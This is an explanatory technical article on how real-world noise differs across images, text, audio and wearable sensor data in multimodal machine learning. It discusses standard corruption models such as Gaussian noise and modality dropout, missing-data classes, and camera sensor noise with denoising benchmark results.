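# Modality Noise Topologies: How Real-World Imperfections Differ Between Images, Text, Audio and Sensor Data

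## What a modality's noise topology is

Machine-learning systems rarely receive clean data, and photographs, text, sound and sensor readings each go wrong in their own way. A blurred photograph from a fast-moving camera still has every pixel, but each pixel's colour has mixed with its neighbours'. Someone typing "cat" in a hurry may hit the key beside the *a* and produce "cst", which has only one wrong letter. A wristband with several sensors can lose data from all of them at once. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Observational Ambulatory Studies* (2024) describes this happening in the mBrain study, where the wristband shut down whenever it lost its Bluetooth link to the wearer's phone and stayed off until the wearer noticed and restarted it by hand.

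Researchers in multimodal machine learning use "noise topology" to mean the distribution and structure of the imperfections common in one kind of input. It matters because a model that is robust to one type of damage is often not robust to another, even a closely related one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites earlier work in which image classifiers tuned on one type of blur were not robust to other types.

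### Where the term comes from

The phrase was in use by 2017, when Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency wrote in their survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* that modalities can differ in predictive power and noise topology. Four years later, Liang, Lyu and colleagues based part of a benchmark on the idea. *MULTIBENCH* (2021) covers 15 datasets and 10 modalities, and defines a modality as one particular way of expressing or experiencing a signal, so images, text, audio and a force sensor's readings each count as one. The benchmark concerns fusion, in which a model combines information from several modalities to make a prediction, as when a speech recogniser uses a video of the speaker's lips along with the sound. Liang, Lyu and colleagues write that different modalities "often display different noise topologies", and their tests use different imperfections for each, such as misspellings for text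 and flips and crops for images.

A year later, Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, included noise among six ways in which modalities differ: their basic elements, how often each element occurs, how the elements fit together, how much information they carry, their noise, and their relevance to a task. The survey treats the study of noise topologies as part of quantification, which means measuring such differences and their effect on models. Its examples are blurs and shifts in images, typing errors that follow the layout of the keyboard, and imperfections that affect several time series at the same time steps. The survey also orders modalities from raw to abstract, with recorded speech near the raw end and the words extracted from it further along. A transcript can therefore contain errors from the transcription as well as noise from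 the recording.

"Topology" is used loosely here. In mathematics it means the study of properties that survive continuous stretching and bending, which these accounts of noise don't involve. According to the survey, a modality's noise topology "determines" the distribution of its imperfections, which makes the topology sound like a cause of the noise. It is simpler to use the term for the distribution itself, together with its structure in space, in time and across inputs. The thesis *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still repeats the survey's definition word for word.

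In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (January 2026), Liang still counts "the natural types of noise and imperfections" among the sources of heterogeneity between modalities, in a list that otherwise closely follows the 2022 one. He leaves how to quantify these kinds of heterogeneity as an open scientific question. When discussing how to combine modalities, he also lists missing, noisy or adversarial inputs among the real-world constraints that a model has to withstand.

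### A corruption as a conditional distribution

A corruption is a rule, usually a random one, that turns a clean input x into a degraded input x′. Its mathematical form is a conditional distribution,

q(x′ | x, s),

which gives, for a clean input x and a severity level s, the probability of every degraded version that might come out. The severity level is the setting that fixes how strong the corruption is.

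The notation follows research on denoising autoencoders, neural networks that learn to rebuild a clean input from a damaged copy. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) writes the corruption process as C(X̃ | X). It draws a clean example X, draws a damaged copy X̃ from C, and trains the network to predict X from X̃. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) gives two common choices for C. One adds normally distributed noise with variance σ² to every value. The other sets values to zero at random, each surviving with probability p, so a lower p means more severe corruption. Severity also affects what a network learns. *Scheduled denoising autoencoders* (2014) points out that masking only a few pixels of an image pushes the learned representation towards coping with local damage.

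MultiBench (Liang et al.) simulates typing errors by replacing each letter, with probability p, with a letter from an adjacent key. The letter *a* has four neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard (*q*, *w*, *s* and *z*). If p is 0.1 and each neighbour is equally likely to be chosen, the probability that "cat" becomes "cst" is 0.9 × (0.1 ÷ 4) × 0.9, or about 2%. The probability that it becomes "cpt" is zero, because the letter *p* is not next to *a*. If replacements were drawn uniformly from the whole alphabet, the two errors would be equally likely.

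The definition uses a distribution rather than a function because real damage varies even at a fixed strength. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's image benchmark of 15 corruption types at five severity levels each, every image therefore gets a different fog pattern. A deterministic rule, such as converting a colour image to grey by a fixed formula, still fits the definition, with all of the probability on a single output.

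One q describes one corruption, though, and a modality meets many. If only one strikes at a time, the noise topology is closer to a weighted mixture,

p(x′ | x) = Σ π(c, s) q_c(x′ | x, s),

where the sum runs over corruption types c and severity levels s, and π(c, s) is the share of real inputs that meet corruption c at severity s. (A clean input counts as severity zero.) Hendrycks and Dietterich include a weight of this kind when they define corruption robustness: it is a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions, with probabilities that approximate how often each occurs in the world. Their headline score then averages the 15 types equally. That is a convenience, since nobody supposes that cameras look through frosted glass as often as they work in poor light. Corruptions also pile up, which the simple mixture ignores. The ImageNet-C images are themselves lightly compressed JPEG files,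 so a picture with added Gaussian noise has a little compression damage as well.

Knowing q can help a learner compensate for corruption. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) models a corruption as a Markov kernel, which is a conditional distribution like q, and studies when such compensation is possible. If T is the corruption's effect on probability distributions and some linear map R undoes it, so that RT is the identity, the learner can adjust its loss function so that averages over corrupted data equal those it would have obtained from clean data. This method doesn't repair individual inputs, and it requires the right T, which is hard to determine for noise in the field.

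### Natural and synthetic noise

Noise can be natural, meaning it was recorded in real use, or synthetic, meaning a program generated it. Wearable devices show why researchers need both. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.6 million day-long recordings from five sensors. None was complete, and on average 49% of a recording was missing, even after the researchers discarded those with more than 80% missing. These "inherited" gaps are real, but nobody knows what readings belong in them, so they can't be used to check whether a model fills them correctly. The researchers therefore created "artificial" gaps by hiding some of the readings they had, and scored the model's reconstruction only there. Each pattern of artificial gaps imitates a particular fault. Hiding scattered patches imitates noise, hiding all sensors for a stretch of time imitates a device taken off the body,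 and hiding one sensor for the whole day imitates a sensor that is switched off.

One compromise between natural and synthetic noise is to copy the shapes of real gaps but place them artificially. In *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data*, Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues (2026) took real gaps from a smartwatch recording, noted which other channels were missing during each, and removed data in the same patterns from stretches where the true readings were known. Many studies use simpler methods. *ADMN* (2025), for instance, varies the quality of its inputs with Gaussian noise, partly "due to its simplicity".

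The word "natural" can mislead in this literature. MultiBench (Liang et al.) calls swapping two adjacent letters natural noise and shuffling a whole word's letters synthetic noise, although a program produces both in its tests. It classifies errors by how closely they resemble real ones, regardless of whether anyone recorded them. If nobody recorded an error, the claim that it is realistic needs evidence.

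Adversarial attacks, wrong labels and mismatched pairs are easy to confuse with a modality's ordinary noise. An adversarial attack is a small change computed to fool a particular model, so it tests the worst case, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by the average case. Wrong labels don't change the input. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), the distribution of inputs stays fixed and only the probability of a label given an input changes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out a separate family of models for label noise, from random flips to fully adversarial ones. In a mismatched pair, such as a photograph with an irrelevant caption, both inputs can be flawless. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) call this cross-modal noise in *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*, which is confusing because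 the term also suggests a fault that affects two modalities together.

### Five questions to ask of any modality

Writing down q in full is out of reach for most real inputs. Five narrower questions capture much of its structure.

1. Does the noise depend on the signal? If it does not, the error x′ − x has the same distribution whatever the clean input was, as with added Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Blur fails this test, because it changes the edge of a roof a great deal and an even patch of sky hardly at all. So does typing, where the letter that the typist meant decides which wrong letters are within reach. Gaps can depend on the signal too: in the recordings of Xu and colleagues, some readings are missing because a filter threw them out as clearly spurious or out of range.

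2. Is it correlated in space or time? When it is not, q is a product of separate terms, one for each letter, pixel or reading, as in the "cst" calculation. The smartwatch that Goodman and colleagues studied, worn by one person with epilepsy, behaved otherwise. Half of its gaps in heart rate lasted 25 minutes or more, and the longest lasted 1,492 minutes, which is over a day. Most gaps in blood oxygen, from the same watch, lasted a single minute. The usual test for methods that fill gaps deletes readings independently at random, and this almost never produces a long outage: with one reading in ten deleted, the chance that 25 given readings in a row all vanish is 10⁻²⁵.

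3. Which wrong values are likely? Gaussian noise makes small errors common and large ones rare. Salt-and-pepper noise turns stray pixels fully black or fully white, and typing errors favour neighbouring keys. Two kinds of noise can therefore spoil the same share of an input and still differ in how easily anyone can spot the damage. A white pixel in a dark region stands out, and "cst" is not a word, but *r* and *t* are also neighbours, and a "cat" that has become a "car" passes any spelling check.

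4. Does it alter values or remove them? Zhang and colleagues treat noisy data and incomplete data as separate problems, and the practical difference is that a removed reading usually leaves a visible hole while an altered one looks like any other. A method that fills in bad data has to know where the bad data are; the survey by Liang and colleagues counts this among the weaknesses of methods that reconstruct noisy or missing modalities. Text blurs the line, since a letter that a fast typist skips leaves no hole at all. The word closes up around it.

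5. Does it strike other modalities too? If each modality fails on its own, the joint distribution over all the degraded inputs is a product of one q per modality. A common-cause failure, in which one event degrades several modalities at once, breaks that product. *Representation Learning for Wearable-Based Applications in the Case of Missing Data* (2024) found both patterns in a single dataset: on some days readings dropped out one sensor type at a time, and on others everything was missing at once, possibly because the wearer was charging the device or had forgotten it.

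The answer to that last question depends partly on how one counts modalities. MultiBench, by Liang and colleagues, treats each stock in a group as a separate modality, with up to 100 in a group, so a market-wide gap in the data would be a failure across modalities. Someone who treated the whole group as one time series would call the same gap a correlation within a single modality. The consequences for a model are the same either way, and they can be severe. In the smartwatch data of Goodman and colleagues, heart rate and the interval between beats come from the same optical sensor, and whenever heart rate was missing, the interval was missing too. The interval therefore couldn't be used to fill in missing heart rates, even though the two predict each other almost perfectly.

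## Fixed additive noise and random modality dropout, and what they assume

Nobody can fully specify the noise topology of most modalities, so researchers testing a model on imperfect data often use two standard corruptions instead. One adds random numbers to every element of the input, and the other deletes an entire modality.

### The two formulas

The first corruption is additive white Gaussian noise,

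x′ = x + e, with e drawn from N(0, s²I).

Here e holds one random number for each element of the input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², where s is the severity level. The identity matrix I means that the noise is independent across elements and equally strong in each.

The second is modality dropout used as a test, though engineers also use it in training. Modality m either stays as it was or becomes zeros:

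x′_m = x_m with probability 1 − p, and 0 with probability p.

Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *MissBench*, write out what this means for several modalities at once. Their benchmark covers sentiment and emotion recognition from text, sound and video. If all M modalities share a missing rate r, the probability of a particular pattern of losses is

P(k₁, …, k_M) = Π (1 − r)^(k_m) · r^(1 − k_m) ÷ (1 − r^M),

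where k_m is 1 if modality m survives and 0 if it does not. Each modality gets its own coin toss, and the denominator rules out the case in which everything vanishes. With three modalities and r = 0.5, the seven remaining patterns are equally likely. Each modality is missing in three of them, or 43% of the time, which is a little under the nominal 50%. *CyIN* (2026) stops its sweep of missing rates at 0.7, close to the two-thirds ceiling that this kind of rule imposes on three modalities. A total blackout never occurs in either test. The pipeline of Pham and colleagues also passes the pattern of losses to the model, so the model knows which modalities are gone.

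Between them the two formulas make six assumptions, and ordinary faults break all of them.

| Simulation | Assumption | Where the formula makes it | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Elements go wrong independently | Each element has its own draw | Blur mixes every pixel with its neighbours |
| Gaussian noise | Noise is equally strong everywhere | One s for all elements | A raindrop on the lens spoils one patch of the picture |
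| Gaussian noise | Content makes no difference | The distribution of e does not involve x | A camera's noise varies more in bright pixels than in dark ones |
| Modality dropout | Loss is all or nothing | A modality is either intact or zero | A wristband loses an hour of readings and keeps the rest |
| Modality dropout | Modalities fail separately | One coin toss each | A flat battery silences several sensors together |
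| Modality dropout | Loss has no link to the outcome | p is the same for every input | Doctors order a scan only for patients who worry them |

### What independence is worth

Independence may look like a technicality, but it largely determines how much harm noise does. Suppose that a device takes n readings of the same quantity, that each reading has an error with standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two readings have correlation ρ. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To get the variance of that sum, add the n variances, each s², and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each ρs². Dividing by n² gives

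variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 readings and s = 1, independent errors (ρ = 0) give the average a variance of 0.01, so it is typically off by about 0.10. If ρ is 0.2, the bracket becomes 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, the variance rises to 0.208 and the average is typically off by about 0.46, even though each reading is as noisy as before. Averaging the 100 correlated readings is about as accurate as averaging five independent ones (100 ÷ 20.8). Taking more readings barely helps, because the typical error cannot fall below √0.2, or about 0.45.

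Neural networks average heavily over neighbouring pixels or over the time steps of a recording. This averaging partly cancels white noise, but not the flicker of a lamp that brightens a whole frame. A model can therefore do well on white noise and badly on correlated noise of the same strength, such as this flicker, and its white-noise score would not show the problem.

### Three ways for data to be missing

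Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, following work by Donald Rubin in 1976. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) applies these classes to whole modalities. Data are missing completely at random if the loss is independent of every other variable. They are missing at random if the loss depends only on recorded variables, and missing not at random if it depends on something unrecorded. The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the loss can follow a strict rule.

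Breast cancer screening can illustrate all three. Choi and colleagues mention it as a case where one test determines whether another takes place. A dataset might have a mammogram for every woman and a biopsy for some.

- If a laboratory mislays samples without regard to whose they are, the biopsies are missing completely at random.
- If doctors take a biopsy only when the mammogram looks abnormal, the biopsies are missing at random. Once we know the mammogram, the absence of a biopsy tells us nothing more about the cancer.
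- If a doctor also orders biopsies for women in whom she felt a lump, and doesn't write the lump down, the biopsies are missing not at random. Two women with identical mammograms now have different chances of a biopsy, for a reason that bears on the cancer and appears nowhere in the data.

Random modality dropout tests a model only against losses like the laboratory's mistake. It removes a modality with the same probability p for every patient, whatever the mammogram showed and whether or not there was a tumour, which is the definition of missing completely at random. Pham and colleagues give each modality its own rate in their "imbalanced" protocol, which is more realistic because sound may fail more often than text. Only two of the eight earlier methods and benchmarks they compare model unequal rates. But the loss is still unrelated to any value in the data. This is also true when the same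 modality is removed from every test example, because the loss doesn't vary from one patient to another.

This has an odd consequence for the popular practice of sweeping p from low to high. If removal ignores content, the examples that lose a modality are a fair sample of all examples. A trained model's expected accuracy at rate p, with one modality at risk, is then

A(p) = (1 − p) × A(complete) + p × A(missing),

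a straight line between two end points. Saeed, Nawaz and colleagues (2024), in *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities*, report that ViLT, a model that classifies dishes from photographs and web text, fell from 91.9% accuracy to 65.9% when 70% of the text was missing at test time. If the removal was random, the formula puts accuracy on the examples without text at about 55%, and that one number contains everything a finer sweep could reveal. Had the text been missing mainly for obscure dishes, the line would no longer apply.

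Choi and colleagues show how much an evaluation can be distorted when data goes missing by a rule instead of at random. They generated 10,000 examples with two random bits as the "modalities" and, in one version, the logical AND of the bits as the answer. They hid the second bit and the answer in 20% of examples with one value of the first bit and 80% of examples with the other, so half of all examples were incomplete. They scored each bit by its AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the full data, the two bits were about equally useful, at 0.83 and 0.84. On the examples that remained complete, the first bit scored 0.66 and the second 0.93. Deleting half the examples at random would have left both scores roughly unchanged.

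Their remedy is to weight each surviving example by the inverse of its probability of surviving, which brought the scores back to 0.83 and 0.85. This requires that data be missing at random and that every kind of example have some chance of being complete. The screening example fails the second condition if no woman with a normal mammogram ever has a biopsy, because there are then no complete examples of such women to weight more heavily.

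### What recent papers do

The two defaults are still in wide use, often together. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *QA-MoE*, present a sentiment-analysis model that estimates how reliable each modality is and relies less on the bad ones. They describe real-world imperfection with a single equation,

u′_m = (1 − I) × (u_m + e),

in which u_m is the sequence of features for modality m, e is Gaussian noise, and I is a random switch that equals 1 with probability η and wipes out the modality. Features are the numbers that a separate, pre-trained program extracts from the raw recording. Here they include 35 measurements of facial muscle movement from the video and 74 acoustic measurements from the sound.

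A second setting, λ, controls the noise. For sound and video, Zhu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of λ times a reference value from the training set. In video, this represents blur and low-light sensor noise, and in sound it represents background noise and sensor jitter. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros with probability λ, to represent anything from minor typos to unreadable sentences. A single trained model sorts clips into seven grades of sentiment with 54.5% accuracy on clean data. Its accuracy falls to 44.6% when λ is 0.3 and η is 20%, and to 26.9% when λ is 0.7 and η is 70%.

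These results cover Gaussian noise and zeros, and they may not hold for blur and typos. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that blur is a convolution, a weighted mixing of neighbouring pixels, but maintain that extra Gaussian variance models it effectively at the feature level. They didn't compare their noisy features with features from blurred video. Zeros are an even weaker stand-in for text errors. When speech recognition software mishears "I can't recommend it" as "I can recommend it", the error reverses the sentiment and leaves no gap in the input for a model to detect.

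*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) injects Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise into each modality's representation to represent sensor errors, transmission artefacts and imperfect preprocessing, though these faults have little in common. *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) varies the scale of Gaussian noise on acoustic and visual features from 0 to 10, but applies it with probability 0.5, so about half of the sequences stay clean even at the highest setting.

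Tsai, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting*, add Gaussian noise to the images themselves, drop random words from text, and drop random columns from tables. They describe this as following MultiBench, but they leave out the typing errors that MultiBench used for text. A few papers go further. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026), for example, tests against both strong artificial noise and weaker corruptions intended to be more realistic.

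### Noise before and after the feature extractor

Much of this noise is added to features that an extractor f has already computed from a clean recording x. The model is therefore tested on f(x) + e, where e is the noise, but in real use it receives f(x′), the features of a damaged recording x′. The two are interchangeable only if the extractor turns real damage into independent Gaussian errors with equal variance, and there's little reason to expect that.

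Even the most favourable case fails. Let the raw damage be white noise d with variance s², small enough for a linear approximation:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d,

where J is the matrix of the extractor's derivatives at x. The error in the features then has covariance s²JJᵀ. This is white only if JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and since J generally changes with x, the error also depends on content. Suppose, for instance, that an extractor computes two features from three pixels, the average of pixels 1 and 2 and the average of pixels 2 and 3. Independent pixel noise of variance 1 gives each feature a variance of 1/2. Because both features include pixel 2, their covariance is 1/4 and their correlation is 0.5. So white noise in the pixels is correlated noise in the features, and the averaging formula shows what that costs.

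Larger damage makes the approximation useless. A program that measures facial muscles has to find the face first. It may fail to do so on a badly blurred frame, and then all 35 measurements go wrong together. Blur may also make a smile look like a neutral expression in frame after frame. Because this error is a bias rather than random scatter, averaging over the clip won't remove it.

When text features come from BERT, a language model that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, zeroing one word's vector afterwards leaves traces of that word in its neighbours' vectors. It also misses the damage that a misspelling in the input can spread to those vectors. For both reasons, testing with zeroed vectors underestimates the effect of real text noise, and it's hard to say in advance by how much.

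Late noise also leaves the extractor untested, although the extractor may fail first. Severity loses its physical meaning, because nobody can say how many pixels of blur correspond to λ = 0.3. The units also differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues scale noise by the spread of features across the training set, while *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* scales it by the spread within each sample, so a speaker whose face hardly moves receives hardly any noise.

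### When the simple tests are enough

These tests persist for good reasons. They take a few lines of code and run on stored features, which suits a dataset such as CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos whose standard protocol uses features extracted in advance. They are easy to repeat exactly, and Pham and colleagues fix the random seeds of their masks for this purpose. Shared settings also save work. Zhu and colleagues adopted an earlier paper's noise protocol, so they could compare their results with the scores that paper had published for three rival methods.

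Gaussian noise is also mathematically convenient. Any linear operation on it gives Gaussian noise with a known covariance, as in the JJᵀ calculation, and minimising squared error is the maximum-likelihood method when errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The choice has some physical basis too, because the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards a normal distribution. Gaussian noise therefore describes the electronic hiss of an amplifier well, though it is a poor description of a dirty lens.

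Zeroing the image is the right test for some questions. If a company ships a product on devices without a camera, every user lacks the image, and zeroing it closely reproduces that situation. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of permanent loss in models that combine text and images, across 27 pairings of architecture and dataset. Removing the image at test time lowered the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. In 26 of the 27 pairings, the model that lost its image also did worse than one trained on text alone. Missing information can't explain this gap, because both models had the same text.

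Researchers can also use noise to control how difficult a modality is to learn from, without trying to imitate real imperfections. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) wanted to study what happens when a model learns more slowly from its weaker modality. They added Gaussian noise to the images of one modality, which both weakened it and slowed the model's learning from it. The noise didn't have to resemble what a camera produces, because their question was about the balance between modalities.

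Finally, removing modalities is an easy test, but it can reveal a flaw in a model without any realistic noise. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, removed modalities from the inputs of three existing classification methods and found that, for a large share of test examples, the model became more confident. They argue that confidence should never rise when information is removed, citing Shannon's principle that information reduces uncertainty. That principle holds on average, but the rule is too strict for individual examples, since two modalities that contradict each other should leave a model less sure than either would alone. Still, a model that frequently becomes more confident as it loses inputs deserves suspicion.

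## Noise from camera sensors

Camera noise is a good starting point for a realistic alternative to fixed Gaussian noise, because engineers can trace most of it to a physical cause. Some comes from the light and some from the sensor. The software that turns sensor readings into a finished picture then changes all of it.

### From light to raw data

During an exposure, each photon a pixel detects frees an electron, and the camera measures the accumulated charge. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels aimed at equally bright patches of wall collect different numbers. This variation is called shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would record it. The number of photons detected follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a steady average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. If the average is 10,000 electrons, the standard deviation is √10,000, or 100.

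Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, even in complete darkness. The camera can subtract the average of this dark current, but the number of electrons freed by heat varies from shot to shot. If a pixel accumulates 20 of them on average during an exposure, they add 20 to the variance of its electron count without adding any signal.

Read noise enters when the circuitry measures and amplifies the charge. Most models treat it as Gaussian, with the same variance at every brightness. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) checked this assumption on a Sony and a Nikon camera. Most of the read noise looked Gaussian, but large errors were more common than a Gaussian predicts. The paper's model also includes row noise, which appears as faint banding. All the pixels in a row share the same random offset, so raw noise is only approximately independent between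 pixels.

Some pixels also convert light into signal slightly more efficiently than their neighbours, so *A Bayesian Hyperprior Approach for Joint Image Denoising and Interpolation* (2017) gives each pixel its own gain factor. These differences produce fixed-pattern noise, which repeats in every photograph, so averaging many shots does not remove it. If gains vary by 1%, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 electron at a signal of 100 electrons and 100 electrons at a signal of 10,000, where it equals the shot noise. Defective pixels are the extreme case, and Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown found in *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* that they made up between 0.05% and 1.86% of the pixels in their phones.

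Researchers disagree about how much fixed-pattern noise still matters. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, confirmed an earlier finding that it is not a relevant component of noise in modern CMOS sensors, the type used in nearly all current cameras. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) keeps it in the noise model and reports that a separate noise distribution for each pixel usually fits better than one for the whole sensor. Both may be right, since the second paper concerns very dark scenes, where small offsets between pixels are large relative to the signal.

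Finally, the camera rounds each measurement to a whole number. If one step of the scale corresponds to q electrons, the rounding error is spread roughly evenly between −q/2 and q/2, with variance q²/12. Steps of 4 electrons add only 1.3 to the variance, against 25 from a read noise of 5 electrons. Clipping matters more in deep shadow. If a truly black pixel has Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and the camera cuts negative readings to zero, the average reading is about 0.4s rather than zero, so averaging many shots gives shadows that are slightly too bright.

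### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances add. If N is the average number of electrons and r is the read noise in electrons,

variance = N + r².

A raw file stores a brightness x between 0 and 1 instead of a number of electrons. If x = 1 corresponds to F electrons, then x = N/F, and dividing the variance by F² gives

variance of x = a·x + b, with a = 1/F and b = r²/F².

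In 2008, Alessandro Foi and three colleagues published a practical method for fitting this Poisson-Gaussian model to a single raw image. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, give a ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ and b ≈ 10⁻⁸ for a Sony A7R at its lowest ISO (amplification) setting. These values imply that F is about 50,000 electrons and the read noise, √b ÷ a, is about 5 electrons. A higher ISO setting makes F smaller because fewer electrons are needed to reach the top of the scale.

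The table uses a read noise of 5 electrons and compares the model with a single fixed variance. This variance is the average of the two pixels' true variances, (125 + 10,025) ÷ 2 = 5,075, which gives a standard deviation of about 71 electrons.

| Signal (electrons) | True noise | True signal-to-noise ratio | Fixed noise | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | √(100 + 25) = 11.2 | 8.9 | 71 | 1.4 |
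| 10,000 | √(10,000 + 25) = 100.1 | 99.9 | 71 | 140 |

The fixed variance gives the shadow more than six times its true noise and the highlight about 30% too little. A denoiser trained on such data would learn to smooth real shadows far too strongly. No single fixed value can fit both pixels, because their true noise differs by a factor of nine.

Many programs simplify the model by drawing all the noise from a heteroscedastic Gaussian, with variance a·x + b. This works well when there are many electrons. In very dim light, the Poisson distribution is noticeably lopsided, and *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) cites work in which using the exact Poisson distribution gave better denoising than the Gaussian approximation.

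### From raw data to a finished picture

Finished pictures usually use sRGB, the standard colour space for screens. Before converting to sRGB, the camera balances the colours, partly by multiplying the red values. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* (Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2018) lists red multipliers of 1.9 to 2.4 for one set of real photographs, which raise the variance of the red noise by a factor of 3.6 to 5.8.

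Demosaicing then creates spatial correlation. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise with variance v, the average has variance v/4, and its covariance with each neighbour is also v/4. The correlation is therefore

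(v/4) ÷ (√v × √v/2) = 0.5.

Independent specks in the raw data thus become soft blotches a few pixels wide. The next step, colour correction, computes each output colour as a weighted sum of all three measured colours, so the noise also becomes correlated between colours.

Gamma compression then raises each brightness to the power 1/2.2, which gives dark tones more of the available levels. It multiplies small noise by the slope of the curve. For the Sony camera, a signal of 100 electrons is a brightness of 0.002, where the slope is about 13.5. A signal of 10,000 electrons is a brightness of 0.2, where the slope is about 1.1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the noise is now 0.77 levels in the dark pixel and 0.56 in the bright one, so the dark pixel has become noisier. Many cameras also add an S-shaped tone curve for contrast. With the curve 3x² − 2x³, which Brooks and colleagues use, the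 noise becomes 0.26 levels in the dark pixel and 0.84 in the bright one, so the bright pixel is noisier again. Any formula for noise in finished pictures therefore depends on the assumed tone curve.

JPEG compression, the last step, rounds the frequency components of small blocks of pixels, which removes some fine noise and spreads the rounding errors across each block. Phones also smooth and sharpen pictures using methods their makers don't publish.

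### What benchmarks of real photographs found

For years, researchers tested denoisers by adding Gaussian noise to clean pictures, because nobody has a perfectly clean copy of a real noisy photograph. For their Darmstadt Noise Dataset, Plötz and Roth instead photographed each scene twice from a tripod, once at a high ISO setting and once at the camera's lowest, with a correspondingly longer exposure. The second shot is nearly free of noise and serves as the reference. They corrected it for small shifts and changes in lighting, and masked anything that had moved. The benchmark has 50 scenes from four cameras, cut into 1,000 crops.

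They scored eight denoisers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and an extra 3 dB means about half the squared error. The table shows three of the eight. BM3D, from 2007, requires no training and filters similar patches of an image together. MLP, a neural network, and TNRD, a learned sequence of filters, had both been trained on Gaussian noise.

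| Method | Raw data | Raw data with equalised noise | Finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |

The middle column shows results for data that was transformed so that the noise had about the same variance at every brightness, then denoised and transformed back. For pure shot noise, 2√N works as the transformation, where N is the count, because its slope is 1/√N, which cancels noise of size √N. Evening out the variance improved MLP's result by 3 dB, so much of its trouble came from noise that varied with brightness. On finished pictures, whose noise is correlated, TNRD did slightly worse than no denoising.

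The strength of the noise mattered as well as its shape. The real noise had an average standard deviation of about 2.7 on the 0–255 scale, whereas the usual tests used at least 10. The available MLP models had been trained at 10, 25 and 35, all much stronger than the real noise. TNRD provides a fairer comparison, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions across a realistic range of strengths and picked the closest match for each crop, but it still performed worse than BM3D.

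The Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset of 2018 extended such tests to phones, whose small sensors leave visible noise even at the lowest ISO setting. Abdelhamed and colleagues photographed ten indoor scenes with five phones, using about four combinations of lighting and camera settings for each. They took 150 consecutive shots of each combination, about 30,000 images in total, and combined them to make a clean reference for each shot. They had to align the shots patch by patch because the picture drifted by up to 4.4 pixels over 500 shots, even on a vibration-controlled table.

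In *Noise Flow*, Abdelhamed, Brubaker and Brown (2019) later trained DnCNN, a standard denoising network, in several ways and tested it on real images from this dataset. It scored 47.08 dB after training on real pairs of noisy and clean images, but 43.63 dB after training on Gaussian noise, which left more than twice the squared error.

Brooks and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Darmstadt photographs, training only on synthetic data. Their network scored 48.51 dB on raw data when they trained it on shot and read noise, and 46.48 dB when they trained it on Gaussian noise. They didn't tell the network how strong the noise was in either case. Some of the 2 dB difference may come from a mismatch in noise strength. They drew the Gaussian standard deviation uniformly from 0.001 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the Gaussian training images were far noisier than the typical Darmstadt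 photograph, which has a standard deviation of about 0.011.

These rankings are now out of date. By late 2018, DnCNN had passed BM3D on Darmstadt's raw data, by 47.37 dB to 47.15 dB, and the best model by Brooks and colleagues had reached 48.89 dB. The photographs are dated too, since most datasets of real noise, according to Bhatt and Kaiser, come from 2018 or earlier and use phones such as the iPhone 7.

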